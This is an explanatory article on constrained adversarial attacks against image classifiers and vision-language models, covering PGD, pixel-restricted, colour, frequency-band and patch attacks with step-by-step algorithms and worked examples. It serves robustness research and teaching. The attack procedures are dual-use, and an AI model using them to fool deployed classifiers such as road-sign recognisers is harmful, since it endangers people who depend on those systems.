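# Constrained adversarial attacks on image classifiers: restricted regions and restricted colour changes

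## What an adversarial example is and what it means to restrict one

An image classifier is a program that takes the numbers making up a picture and outputs a label, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model misclassifies it while a person still sees the original class. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that alterations too slight for a person to see can make neural networks misclassify pictures. Their attack could change every pixel, provided the total change stayed small. The attacks covered here are restricted differently. Some may change only one corner, the background or a few scattered pixels, and others may only shift the colours.

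Newer models have the weakness too. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) altered the input images of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open models that answer questions about images, and both became less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision was the less accurate of the two on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell less. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list resistance to small changes among the problems that "remain largely unsolved to this day", despite a decade of work on defences.

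### Scores, goals and access

A network receives a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels as a list of 268,203 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. From these it computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model classifies the picture as a cat. The loss measures how wrong the model is about a picture whose true class is known. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the picture does show a cat, the loss is 0.17, and it would rise to 2.3 if the probability of cat dropped to 0.1. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the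 network fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat untargeted attacks as strictly less powerful. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its stated goal, so it means little unless the reader knows that goal. When Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, attacked the Inception v3 network, they succeeded in 79% of cases if the target class had to reach 90% confidence, 91% if it only had to rank first, and 98% if any wrong label counted.

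Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the loss. A black-box attacker does not have them, though some can submit pictures and see the probabilities, or at least the label, that the model returns. Black-box attacks often rely on transfer, in which an attack made on one model also succeeds on another. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and uses the resulting picture on the target. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming a white-box attacker when testing a defence, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not necessarily the reverse.

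### Measuring a change

The size of a change is usually measured with a norm. For example, we can make two different changes to a four-pixel greyscale image with the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.95).

| Alteration | New pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes a lot | (0.70, 0.50, 0.50, 0.95) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every pixel changes a little | (0.30, 0.60, 0.40, 0.85) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

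L0 counts the pixels that differ. In colour pictures, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the second row, this is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest alteration the attacker may make under the chosen measure. Of the two alterations, an L0 budget of 1 allows only the first, and an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the second.

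A common L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. An attacker who changes all 268,203 numbers of the larger picture by that much produces an L2 change of about 16, roughly nine times the L2 change from turning one pixel from black to white. L2 is the *p* = 2 case of a family of measures that raise the size of each change to a power *p*, add the results and take the *p*-th root. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tried values of *p* from 1 to 2 on several families of networks. They found the best compromise between changes concentrated in few pixels and changes that vary smoothly at around 1.3 to 1.5, a range hardly anyone had explored.

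### The general problem, and one step of PGD

Write T(x) for the set of all pictures that the attacker may produce from the picture x. This set, together with what the attacker knows of the model, is the threat model. If y is the true class and L the loss, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ in T(x)

In an ordinary norm attack, T(x) contains every image within ε of x whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Other attacks have the same goal but define T(x) differently.

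The standard way to search is projected gradient descent (PGD): repeated small steps that raise the loss, each followed by a return to the allowed set. The gradient lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the L∞ version as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gradient of L at xₜ) )

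where α is the step size and Π replaces a picture with the nearest one in T(x). On the four-pixel picture, let ε be 0.10 and α be 0.06, and suppose that the gradient is (2.0, −0.3, 0.1, 0.7). Only the signs matter. The first, third and fourth pixels go up by 0.06 and the second goes down, which gives (0.26, 0.44, 0.56, 1.01). No pixel can be brighter than 1, so Π pulls the last value back to 1.00, and the step is complete. If the signs stay the same, the next step leads to (0.32, 0.38, 0.62, 1.06), and now the budget matters as well: no pixel may end up more than 0.10 from where it began, so the result is (0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 1.00). A targeted attack runs the same procedure but lowers the loss for the class it wants.

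PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst picture in T(x). Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and got very similar losses every time, which suggested that other methods using only gradients would not do much better. But some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, and Carlini and colleagues warn that PGD can then fail on a model that a different attack breaks. So although a successful attack proves that T(x) contains an adversarial example, a failed one may only mean that the search was poor.

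### Where the picture may change, and how

One way to restrict an attack is to fix the place. A mask m is an array of zeros and ones marking which pixels the attacker may change, and the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and z holds the attacker's replacement values. With m = (0, 0, 0, 1), the first three pixels of the small picture stay as they were and the fourth takes whatever value z supplies. PGD needs little adjustment: it takes its steps on z alone, and only where m is 1. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) uses a close relative, x + N ⊙ M, which adds noise N inside the mask M and does not overwrite what was there. If the noise may take any size, both formulas reach the same pictures. They differ once the noise has a small budget.

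A patch attack uses the first formula on one small connected region and sets no budget inside it. In an experiment by Karmon and colleagues, the region was a square of 42 by 42 pixels in a picture of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area. A pixel inside such a square can change from black to white, which is roughly 32 times the change the 8/255 budget allows. Adding a mask to an attack that keeps its budget can only remove options. A patch attack adds the mask but drops the budget, so its T(x) contains pictures that faint noise over the whole image cannot produce, and lacks others that such noise can. A restricted attack is therefore not necessarily weaker, and which of the two does more damage has to be tested on each model.

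The other way is to restrict how the colours change. In the formula x′ = f(x), a single colour function f maps each colour to a new one, and the same f applies to every pixel. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) introduced this as a general class of threat model in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. In the small picture, the two middle pixels both have the value 0.50, so any f must give them the same new value. PGD sent one to 0.40 and the other to 0.60, which no colour function can do. But an f that darkens everything by a fifth gives (0.16, 0.40, 0.40, 0.76). One pixel has moved by 0.19, nearly twice the budget in the PGD example, yet the picture is only slightly darker. A uniform change preserves edges and shading, so the attacker can make a larger one. Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that a brightness change followed by small pixel-by-pixel noise can produce pictures that neither can produce alone.

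*ColorFool* (2019) calls an attack *restricted* if a norm limits its changes, and *unrestricted* if it can change colours freely. These terms can mislead, because an attack that can change only colour is still under a restriction.

### Colour spaces

Colour attacks also need a measure of the distance between two colours. Most classifiers take RGB, the amounts of red, green and blue, but distance in RGB matches perceived difference only weakly, and RGB mixes brightness with hue. HSV describes a colour by hue, saturation (how vivid it is) and value (roughly, how bright). It makes it easy to change only the hue, but its distances match perceived difference no better than RGB's. CIELAB and CIELUV, two standards from the International Commission on Illumination, separate lightness from two colour coordinates and space colours so that equal distances look about equally different. Delta E measures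 colour difference in CIELAB. Its simplest version is the straight-line distance between two colours, and a value of around 2 is close to the smallest difference that people notice side by side. The choice of colour space affects how natural the altered images look. When Laidlaw and Feizi ran the same attack in RGB and in CIELUV, the RGB version left bright green blotches and the CIELUV version looked far more natural.

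### Reasons for restricting an attack

One reason to restrict an attack is to match what an attacker can physically do. Someone with a printer can put a sticker on a road sign but cannot set individual pixels inside a car's camera, so T(x) should contain only what stickers can achieve. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to attacks on models that read loan applications or network traffic. It requires every altered record to satisfy a list of conditions g(x) ≤ b, such as a plausible ratio of debt to income.

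Researchers also want the picture to still look natural to people, and norms are a poor guide to that. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), people notice colour changes less when whole groups of pixels change together, which is the argument for colour attacks.

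The third reason to restrict an attack to a region is to find a model's weaknesses rather than to simulate an attacker. If changing only the background flips the label, the background can sway the model. Karmon and colleagues were looking for such blind spots and did not attempt a physical attack. This kind of result shows that those pixels can decide the label when someone has optimised them, but not that the model relies on them in ordinary pictures.

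### The dispute over small norms

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which of these threat models any real attacker faces. They reviewed the defence papers that appealed to security and found that almost all of them assumed the attacker receives a random picture and may add a change of norm at most ε. They then described a range of situations. An attacker might need a change that nobody can detect, a change that only preserves the content, an input that does not look suspicious, or an input that carries some required content, or might be free to submit anything at all. They searched for a real product or service in which the attacker has to remain undetectable, and found no compelling case.

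In one of their examples, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the frame or film a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. In another, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

Even for an attacker who did have to stay undetectable, a norm would be the wrong measure. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a huge one in any norm. Images that mean different things can also be close together in a norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which a 3 and a 7 differ in only 63 of their 784 pixels. A noisy copy of a digit that anyone would still read correctly can be further from the original in L0 and L2 than a different digit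 is.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained in 2017. It still classified more than 89% of digits correctly under L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and nobody had broken it under those rules. The new attack left the strokes and their immediate surroundings alone but changed the rest of the background freely, which reduced accuracy to zero. A cruder attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to find an error. The network's robustness under one T(x) had not carried over to another, even though every digit remained legible.

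Defenders of small-norm research accept most of this criticism. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, added a note to it saying that such research can be useful basic science with later consequences for security. Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, call the norm threat model "highly limited" but defend it as a clean test because its exact definition lets others check and refute claims of robustness. They add that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defences, also describes resistance to small-norm changes as necessary but not sufficient. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) adds that the obvious replacement for a norm, "means the same to a person", is not available because nobody can write it as a formula. Rando and colleagues still cite norm-bounded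 attacks as an example of a narrow, well-defined problem on which researchers can measure progress.

The case for the clean test is good, but the test is strictly necessary only where the realistic attacker could also produce the small-norm pictures. Someone who uploads an image file can produce them, but someone with a sticker cannot, so for the sticker attacker a model's failure against faint noise is only a warning. Constrained attacks only partly answer the objection of Gilmer and colleagues. A patch is far easier to print and place by hand than a small-norm perturbation, but anyone who can stick a patch on a stop sign can also cover the sign. A security argument for studying the patch therefore needs a reason why the attacker would prefer it, for instance that the sign must still look ordinary to passers-by.

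## How much power an attacker loses when fewer inputs can change

A linear model gives the simplest estimate of what a restriction costs. Every pixel has a fixed weight, and the score is

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose the model outputs "cat" when the score is above zero and "dog" when it is below. For a picture of a cat, the score is the margin, the amount the attacker has to subtract from it. Many neural networks are approximately linear over small changes, so the estimate is useful for them too.

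### What each restriction costs on a linear model

Changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker does best by lowering every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raising every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If only the pixels in a set V may change, the sum runs over V alone. The general rule for an Lp budget is

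largest change in score = ε · (sum over V of |wᵢ|^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The part after ε is the q-norm of the weights on V. For L∞, q is 1 and the norm is the sum of the absolute weights. For L2, q is 2 and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For L1, where the budget limits the total of all the changes, q is infinite and the norm is the largest absolute weight. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) proves the equivalent rule that the smallest budget needed to reach the boundary between the classes is the margin divided by this norm.

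A colour function has less freedom, because it must move all pixels of one colour together. If each colour may move by at most ε, the rule becomes

largest change in score = ε · (sum over colour groups of |sum of the group's weights|)

Weights of opposite sign within a group cancel before the absolute value is taken. An example is six grey pixels with weights (3, −2, 1, −1, 2, −2), a margin of 0.6 and an L∞ budget of 0.1.

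| What the attacker may change | Calculation | Largest fall in score | New label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel separately | 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2) | 1.1 | yes |
| All pixels by the same amount | 0.1 × \|3 − 2 + 1 − 1 + 2 − 2\| | 0.1 | no |
| Colour groups {1,2}, {3,5}, {4,6} | 0.1 × (1 + 3 + 3) | 0.7 | yes |
| Pixels 1 and 2 only | 0.1 × (3 + 2) | 0.5 | no |
| Pixels 1 and 2 only, with no budget | (3 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.5) | 2.5 | yes |

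The last row assumes that both pixels start at mid-grey. If pixel 1 starts white and pixel 2 starts black, the fall is 5. If pixel 1 starts black and pixel 2 starts white, the attacker gains nothing, because neither pixel can move further in the useful direction.

In the third row, the picture determines which pixels belong together, and the attacker can't change the grouping. Large groups greatly reduce the attacker's power. If the signs within a group were random, the weights of 100 pixels would add up to only about 10 times a typical weight, compared with 100 times if each pixel could change freely. The attacker would keep about a tenth of the power and would have to make up the difference with a larger colour change.

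The loss of power also depends on the norm. An attacker confined to pixels 1 and 2 keeps 5/11 (45%) of its power under L∞ and √13/√23 (75%) under L2. Under L1 it loses no power, because pixel 1 has the largest weight.

### The scaling law

If V is a random selection of k out of n inputs, it should contain about k/n of the total of |wᵢ|^q. Taking the q-th root gives the law: an attack on k random inputs with budget ε is about as strong as an attack on the whole picture with budget

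ε · (k/n)^(1/q)

With 1% of the inputs, an L∞ attacker is left with a hundredth of the budget and an L2 attacker with a tenth.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on ResNet50, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the picture), using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each picture enters the network as 150,528 numbers. For each of 10,000 pictures, they chose a random subset of these numbers, ran 16 steps of PGD on only that subset, and recorded whether the network's answer was wrong. They repeated this for a range of budgets and subset sizes. Attacks on small subsets needed a much larger ε to succeed as often, but the success curves for all subset sizes nearly coincided when plotted against ε · (k/n) for L∞, or ε · √(k/n) for L2. Smaller networks showed the same pattern on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

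Success dropped significantly only when fewer than about 10% of the inputs could change. This threshold depends on the attacker's budget. By the law, restricting an L∞ attack to 10% of the inputs is equivalent to cutting its budget tenfold, and how much that lowers success depends on how much budget the attacker had to spare. The success rate also includes pictures that the network got wrong without any attack, about 27% of the validation set.

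With some standard step sizes, PGD did not use up its budget, so the attack was weaker than ε suggested. The experiment, and any repeat of it, therefore needs a step size derived from the size of the subset. The law fits less well for L1, where power depends on the largest weight in V. A fairly large random subset usually contains a weight close to the largest one overall, so shrinking V weakens the attack only slightly at first.

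The L2 version is older. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if a change must lie within a random set of k directions out of n, the smallest successful change is about √(n/k) times as large as the smallest unrestricted one. A direction can be any pattern spread over the picture, not just a single pixel. The result holds for linear classifiers and for others whose decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) curves little enough. The change has to be ten times as large with 1% of the directions, and about 400 times as large with a single random direction on an ImageNet picture. This explains why a network can withstand random noise and still fail against an attack.

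Across four combinations of network and dataset, averaged over 1,000 pictures each, the measured factor was within 10% of the predicted √(n/k), even when only 1% of the directions were available. In a demonstration, the attack could use only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, which cut the number of directions by a factor of 228. The resulting picture looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

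Restricted attacks can still succeed partly because a picture has many adversarial directions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove that if a perturbation can succeed with only a fraction α of the steepest possible rise in loss, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions are steep enough. They found an average of 44 such directions per picture on a simple MNIST network and 15 on a convolutional network, using a generous L2 budget of 5, equivalent to turning 25 pixels from black to white. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the simple network 99% of the time, so a restriction has to rule out the mixtures too to stop the attack.

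The scaling law can roughly estimate a patch's power. Suppose a patch covers 2% of the picture and may contain anything. A pixel with value a can fall by a or rise by 1 − a, so it can move 0.5 on average in the direction the attacker needs, and at most 1. Multiplying by 0.02 gives 0.01 to 0.02. The patch should therefore be about as powerful as noise over the whole picture with an L∞ budget of 2.5/255 to 5/255, somewhat below the common 8/255.

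This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The law describes random subsets, whereas a patch is connected and the attacker may choose its position, so the patch may cover much more or much less than 2% of the total weight. Godfrey and colleagues point out that particular subsets can probably do better than random ones. Turning a pixel from black to white also takes the network well outside the range where it is nearly linear.

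*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures the error of the linear estimate for changes of this size. It proves that the error for one fully changed pixel can be as large as the local curvature allows, and does not shrink towards zero as it does for faint noise. On five ImageNet networks, partway through an attack, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing another pixel was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the gradient was close to useless for predicting that effect.

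### Attacks on scattered pixels

So far the set V has been random or given. An attacker with an L0 budget may change any k pixels to any colour, and most of the difficulty is in choosing which pixels to change. On a linear model with a fixed change per pixel, the best choice is the k pixels with the largest absolute weights. In the six-pixel example, two random pixels hold on average 3.7 of the total weight of 11, and the best two hold 5. Choosing pixels is harder on a network, because the effect of each pixel depends on which others have already changed.

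Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced an early method, the Jacobian saliency map attack. It is a targeted attack and works as follows:

1. Compute how fast the output for every class changes with every pixel. The table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian.
2. Give a pixel a score of zero if brightening it would lower the target class or raise the other classes taken together. Otherwise, multiply the rise in the target by the fall in the others.
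3. Change the best pixels, remove any that have reached black or white from the search, and recompute.
4. Stop when the network outputs the target class or the pixel limit runs out.

Very few single pixels pass the test in step 2, so the attack searches for pairs that pass together. In the paper's example, one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but fails because it also raises the other classes at 0.1. A second lowers the other classes at 6 but fails because it also lowers the target at 0.5. Together they pass, raising the target at 4.5 and lowering the other classes at 5.9. On MNIST digits, the attack reached the target class 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of 784. Searching for pairs takes more computation on larger images, because a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs, compared with about 307,000 in an MNIST image.

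The one-pixel attack is a black-box attack that needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradients. It uses differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate is five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. To make a new candidate, the search takes an existing one and adds a scaled difference between two others. It keeps the new candidate if the network gives the true class a lower probability than it did with the old one.

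SparseFool finds a nearby point on the decision boundary, approximates the boundary with a flat surface through that point, and works out which few pixel values to change to move the image across the surface. Because the real boundary is curved, it then repeats the procedure from the new image. Its weakness is that it relies on a linear approximation of the network, which predicts the effect of large pixel changes badly, and those are the changes it makes.

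Sparse-RS, another black-box attack, avoids the problem by trial and error. It starts with k random pixels and gives each a random colour whose values are all either 0 or 1. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for other random ones and keeps the swap only if the loss improves for the attacker. It swaps many pixels at a time early on and only one or two towards the end.

A search is far more likely to succeed if it keeps only the changes that improve the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* works through a simplified case with 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of those to be helpful. A search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. A search that accepts every step, guided by a gradient that carries no information, would succeed about once in 70 million.

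Sparse PGD, the main competing white-box attack, accepts every step. It gives each pixel an adjustable score that determines whether the attack can change it, alternates gradient steps on the scores and the colours, and selects new pixels when progress stalls. Researchers currently measure robustness with sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two versions of sparse PGD and Sparse-RS, and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of the three attacks succeeds.

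*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two ideas in one attack, called GRS. The attack uses the gradient, with some randomness, to choose which pixels to add and which to drop, and uses the gradient's sign to set the colour of each new pixel. It then uses the true loss to decide whether to keep the swap, and does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap. Removing the acceptance rule raised the share of pictures that survived the attack by 9 to 29 percentage points. GRS matched sparse-AutoAttack to within a percentage point, or beat it, in 17 of 18 main settings, with less than half the maximum compute. The table gives the accuracy left on 1,000 ImageNet pictures when a picture counts as correct only if all of these attacks fail on it.

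| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L∞ noise | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| XCiT-S12, trained against L∞ noise | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

XCiT-S12 is a transformer, a network that divides a picture into squares and relates them to one another. Changing fifty pixels, or 0.1% of each of these pictures, is enough to make the ordinary network misclassify nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, where a picture has 1,024 pixels, sparse-AutoAttack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 5.7% when it could change five pixels and to 0.1% when it could change ten.

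Results like these depend heavily on the search method. Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse PGD kept 75% to 84% accuracy when sparse PGD attacked them with 20 pixels, but only 35% and 61% against Sparse-RS. Testing them with the gradient attack alone would have greatly overstated their robustness. GRS lowered the second network's accuracy further, to 58%, even though every measurement of single moves suggested that the gradient should mislead it there. The paper does not explain this result.

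Scattered dots are hard to reproduce on a real object because a camera at a different distance would blur or shift them, so these attacks are mostly useful for diagnosing weaknesses in classifiers. They show that a classifier can mislabel an image even when nearly all of its pixels are unchanged.

### Attacks within a frequency band

A restriction can also apply to patterns that cover the whole picture. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each with a direction, a strength and a frequency. Low-frequency waves vary slowly and make up broad shading, while high-frequency waves make up fine texture and sharp edges. If the attacker may change the strengths of only some waves, V is the set of those wave patterns. With an L2 budget of ε, the largest change in a linear score is ε times the length of the part of w made up of those waves.

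If the six pixels of the earlier example are in a row, shifting all of them by 0.1 in the same direction is the lowest-frequency change, and it moves the score by 0.1. Making them alternately darker and lighter by 0.1 is the highest-frequency change, and it moves the score by 1.1, the most the budget allows. This linear model is sensitive to high frequencies because the signs of its weights alternate.

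In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran an attack restricted to a band of frequencies on Qwen3-VL-2B, an open model that answers questions about images. Each iteration took an ordinary PGD step, removed all frequencies outside the band from the accumulated change, and clipped the result to the L∞ budget. Clipping can put a little of the change back outside the band, but plots of the finished perturbations showed that most of it stayed inside. With a budget of 8/255 and 400 questions, the attack succeeded 79.0% of the time with low frequencies, 82.3% with high frequencies and 81.3% with no band restriction.

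An unrestricted attacker can make every change that a high-frequency attacker can, so with a perfect search it would do at least as well. The difference is four questions out of 400, well within chance. Neither band is safe at this budget. The budget is large enough for attacks in both bands to succeed, so the experiment cannot show which band the model is more sensitive to. Smaller budgets would distinguish them better. Random noise in either band also changed about half of the answers, so this model is fragile even without an optimised attack.

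Wani and colleagues also removed frequencies from unattacked pictures. Removing either the high or the low frequencies changed answers. Unlike a successful attack, this is direct evidence that the model uses both in ordinary pictures.

Other evidence suggests that the most useful frequency band depends on the type of network. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which normally trained networks were more sensitive to high-frequency changes. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered adversarial examples and found that attacks worked through the middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks and through the low and middle frequencies in transformers. Similarly, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examined PGD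 perturbations on ImageNet and found a strong reliance on middle frequencies in ViT-B/16, a standard transformer.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used methods from the study of human vision to measure how sensitive two InternVL3 models, which take both images and text, were to patterns of different frequencies. It then added random noise in one frequency band at a time. Noise at the frequencies where a model was most sensitive lowered its accuracy more than noise of the same overall size at other frequencies.

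A high-frequency attack that succeeds with a small perturbation budget shows that fine detail that people barely notice can outweigh more noticeable shapes in the classifier's decision. Blurring or shrinking the picture may undo the attack. A successful low-frequency attack shows that the weakness extends beyond fine detail. Blurring will not remove the perturbation, but people see it more easily. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) found low-frequency changes too visible for an attack meant to go unnoticed.

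Many published frequency attacks do not strictly confine the perturbation to the chosen frequencies. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) gives their general form, in which the attack transforms the altered picture, masks its frequencies, transforms it back, and computes the gradient of the loss from the result. The mask influences each step, but the budget is still an ordinary norm on pixels. In an L∞ attack, taking the sign of the gradient can spread the change back into the other frequencies. Kouni and colleagues argue that, because of this mismatch, nobody has properly explained why such attacks succeed or which frequencies they should use.

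Their own attack describes the picture with overlapping patterns that each have a position as well as a frequency, and limits a weighted norm of the change in those patterns instead of picking one frequency band. They report that it beats the attacks they compared it with, including on networks it was not made for. If this result holds up, the choice between "high" and "low" frequencies may have been too crude, since a useful perturbation can combine frequencies differently in different parts of the picture.

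Using low frequencies can also save a black-box attacker queries. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) targets models that return only a label. Its method adds random noise until the label changes, then searches for a point on the decision boundary. From there it tries many small random nudges and records which ones produce a new label. It reverses the nudges that left the original label in place and averages them with the rest to estimate the direction that crosses the boundary fastest. It then returns to the original picture and moves in that direction until the label changes. Drawing the nudges from low frequencies alone reduced the number of queries, and the method also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service.

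Restricting an attack to low frequencies can save queries only if those frequencies hold more of the gradient than a random set of directions of the same size, so the saving is evidence that the model is unusually sensitive to them. Liu and colleagues attribute the saving to a fixed number of nudges covering a small set of directions more densely, but denser coverage alone would not be enough. If the attacker picks k of n directions at random and makes far fewer than k queries, the estimate within the set improves by a factor of about √(n/k), while by the square-root law of Fawzi and colleagues, the set contains only about √(k/n) of the gradient's length, so the two factors cancel.

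## How a patch attack fills one chosen region

A patch attacker can put anything inside one small connected region, and must choose its content and location. Two early papers developed methods for choosing the content. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) aimed to make a sticker that would cause a classifier to assign any scene to a chosen class, wherever the sticker was placed. Karmon and colleagues used a much smaller square to look for a network's blind spots. Their method, LaVAN, is easier to follow.

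### LaVAN on a single picture

LaVAN starts from a picture, a target class and a mask. In the Inception v3 experiment described earlier, the mask was a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture. It sat near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object. Write Z for a logit. The attack looks for the patch contents z that maximise

Z(target class) − Z(top class), for the picture x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z

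Karmon and colleagues used logits because the softmax ties all the probabilities together, and separating the classes made the search converge faster. The procedure is:

1. Fill the patch with zeros.
2. Compute how fast each of the two logits changes with every value in the patch.
3. Subtract the top class's gradient from the target's, multiply by a step size, and add the result to the patch.
4. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
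5. Repeat until the target class reaches 90% probability, or give up after 10,000 steps.

Suppose one value in the patch is 0.95, and raising it increases the target class's logit at a rate of 3 and decreases the top class's logit at a rate of 1. The target's logit minus the top class's therefore increases at a rate of 4. With a step size of 0.05, the update adds 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to the value, giving 1.15, which is then clipped to 1.

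The printed algorithm has two problems. Step 3 subtracts the update, which would lower the target class's score, although the paper's objective requires adding it. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) reprints the algorithm with the same sign. The algorithm also uses the gradient for whichever class currently scores highest. Once that class is the target, the two gradients are identical and the patch stops changing, perhaps while the target is still well below 90%. The formula in the paper's text avoids this by using the original class throughout.

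The single-picture success rates of 79%, 91% and 98% given earlier come from a version without step 4. The paper's counts for these rates are inconsistent. It describes 100 trials, then reports success in 79% of 110, and later mentions 75 successes out of 100.

These patches were extremely fragile because the optimisation had fitted them to the exact pixels around them. When Karmon and colleagues shifted one by a single pixel, the network went back to the original class with high confidence. A patch moved to another picture also failed, unless they copied a wide border of its old surroundings with it.

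### Making a patch that works anywhere

To make a universal patch, Karmon and colleagues randomly chose one of 100 training pictures and any possible position for the patch at every step. They stopped once the target class had reached 90% probability 30 times in a row. They made patches for 14 target classes and pasted each into the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures.

| Result on the new pictures | Values kept between 0 and 1 | Values unlimited |
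|---|---|---|
| Target class at 90% probability or more | 28.3% | 43% |
| Target class ranked first | 74.1% | 89% |
| Any wrong label | 78.9% | 100% |

Only the middle column describes real pictures. Without clipping, which limits how far a pixel can move, the attack can set a useful pixel to 5 or 50 and gain far more from it. No image file or screen can show a pixel brighter than white, so the attacker would have to feed these values straight into the network. Karmon and colleagues compare the unclipped attack to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye.

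Success rates also varied widely between classes around the 74.1% average. The baseball patch succeeded on more than 90% of the pictures from most source classes, whereas the volcano patch rarely succeeded on even a third. Nearly all the patches did poorly on pictures of academic gowns. Karmon and colleagues suspect that a target class with a distinctive local pattern is easier to fit into a small square than one that depends on the layout of the whole scene, but 14 targets are too few to tell whether this is true.

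Brown and colleagues also varied the size and the angle. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the picture that results from transforming the patch p by t (a rotation and a scaling, for instance) and pasting it onto the picture x at location l. Their patch is

p̂ = the p that maximises the average of log Pr(target class | A(p, x, l, t)) over random x, l and t

Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises an attack for its average effect over random conditions. At each step, the attacker picks random images, positions, sizes and angles, pastes the patch in accordingly, and calculates how each of the patch's pixels affects the average.

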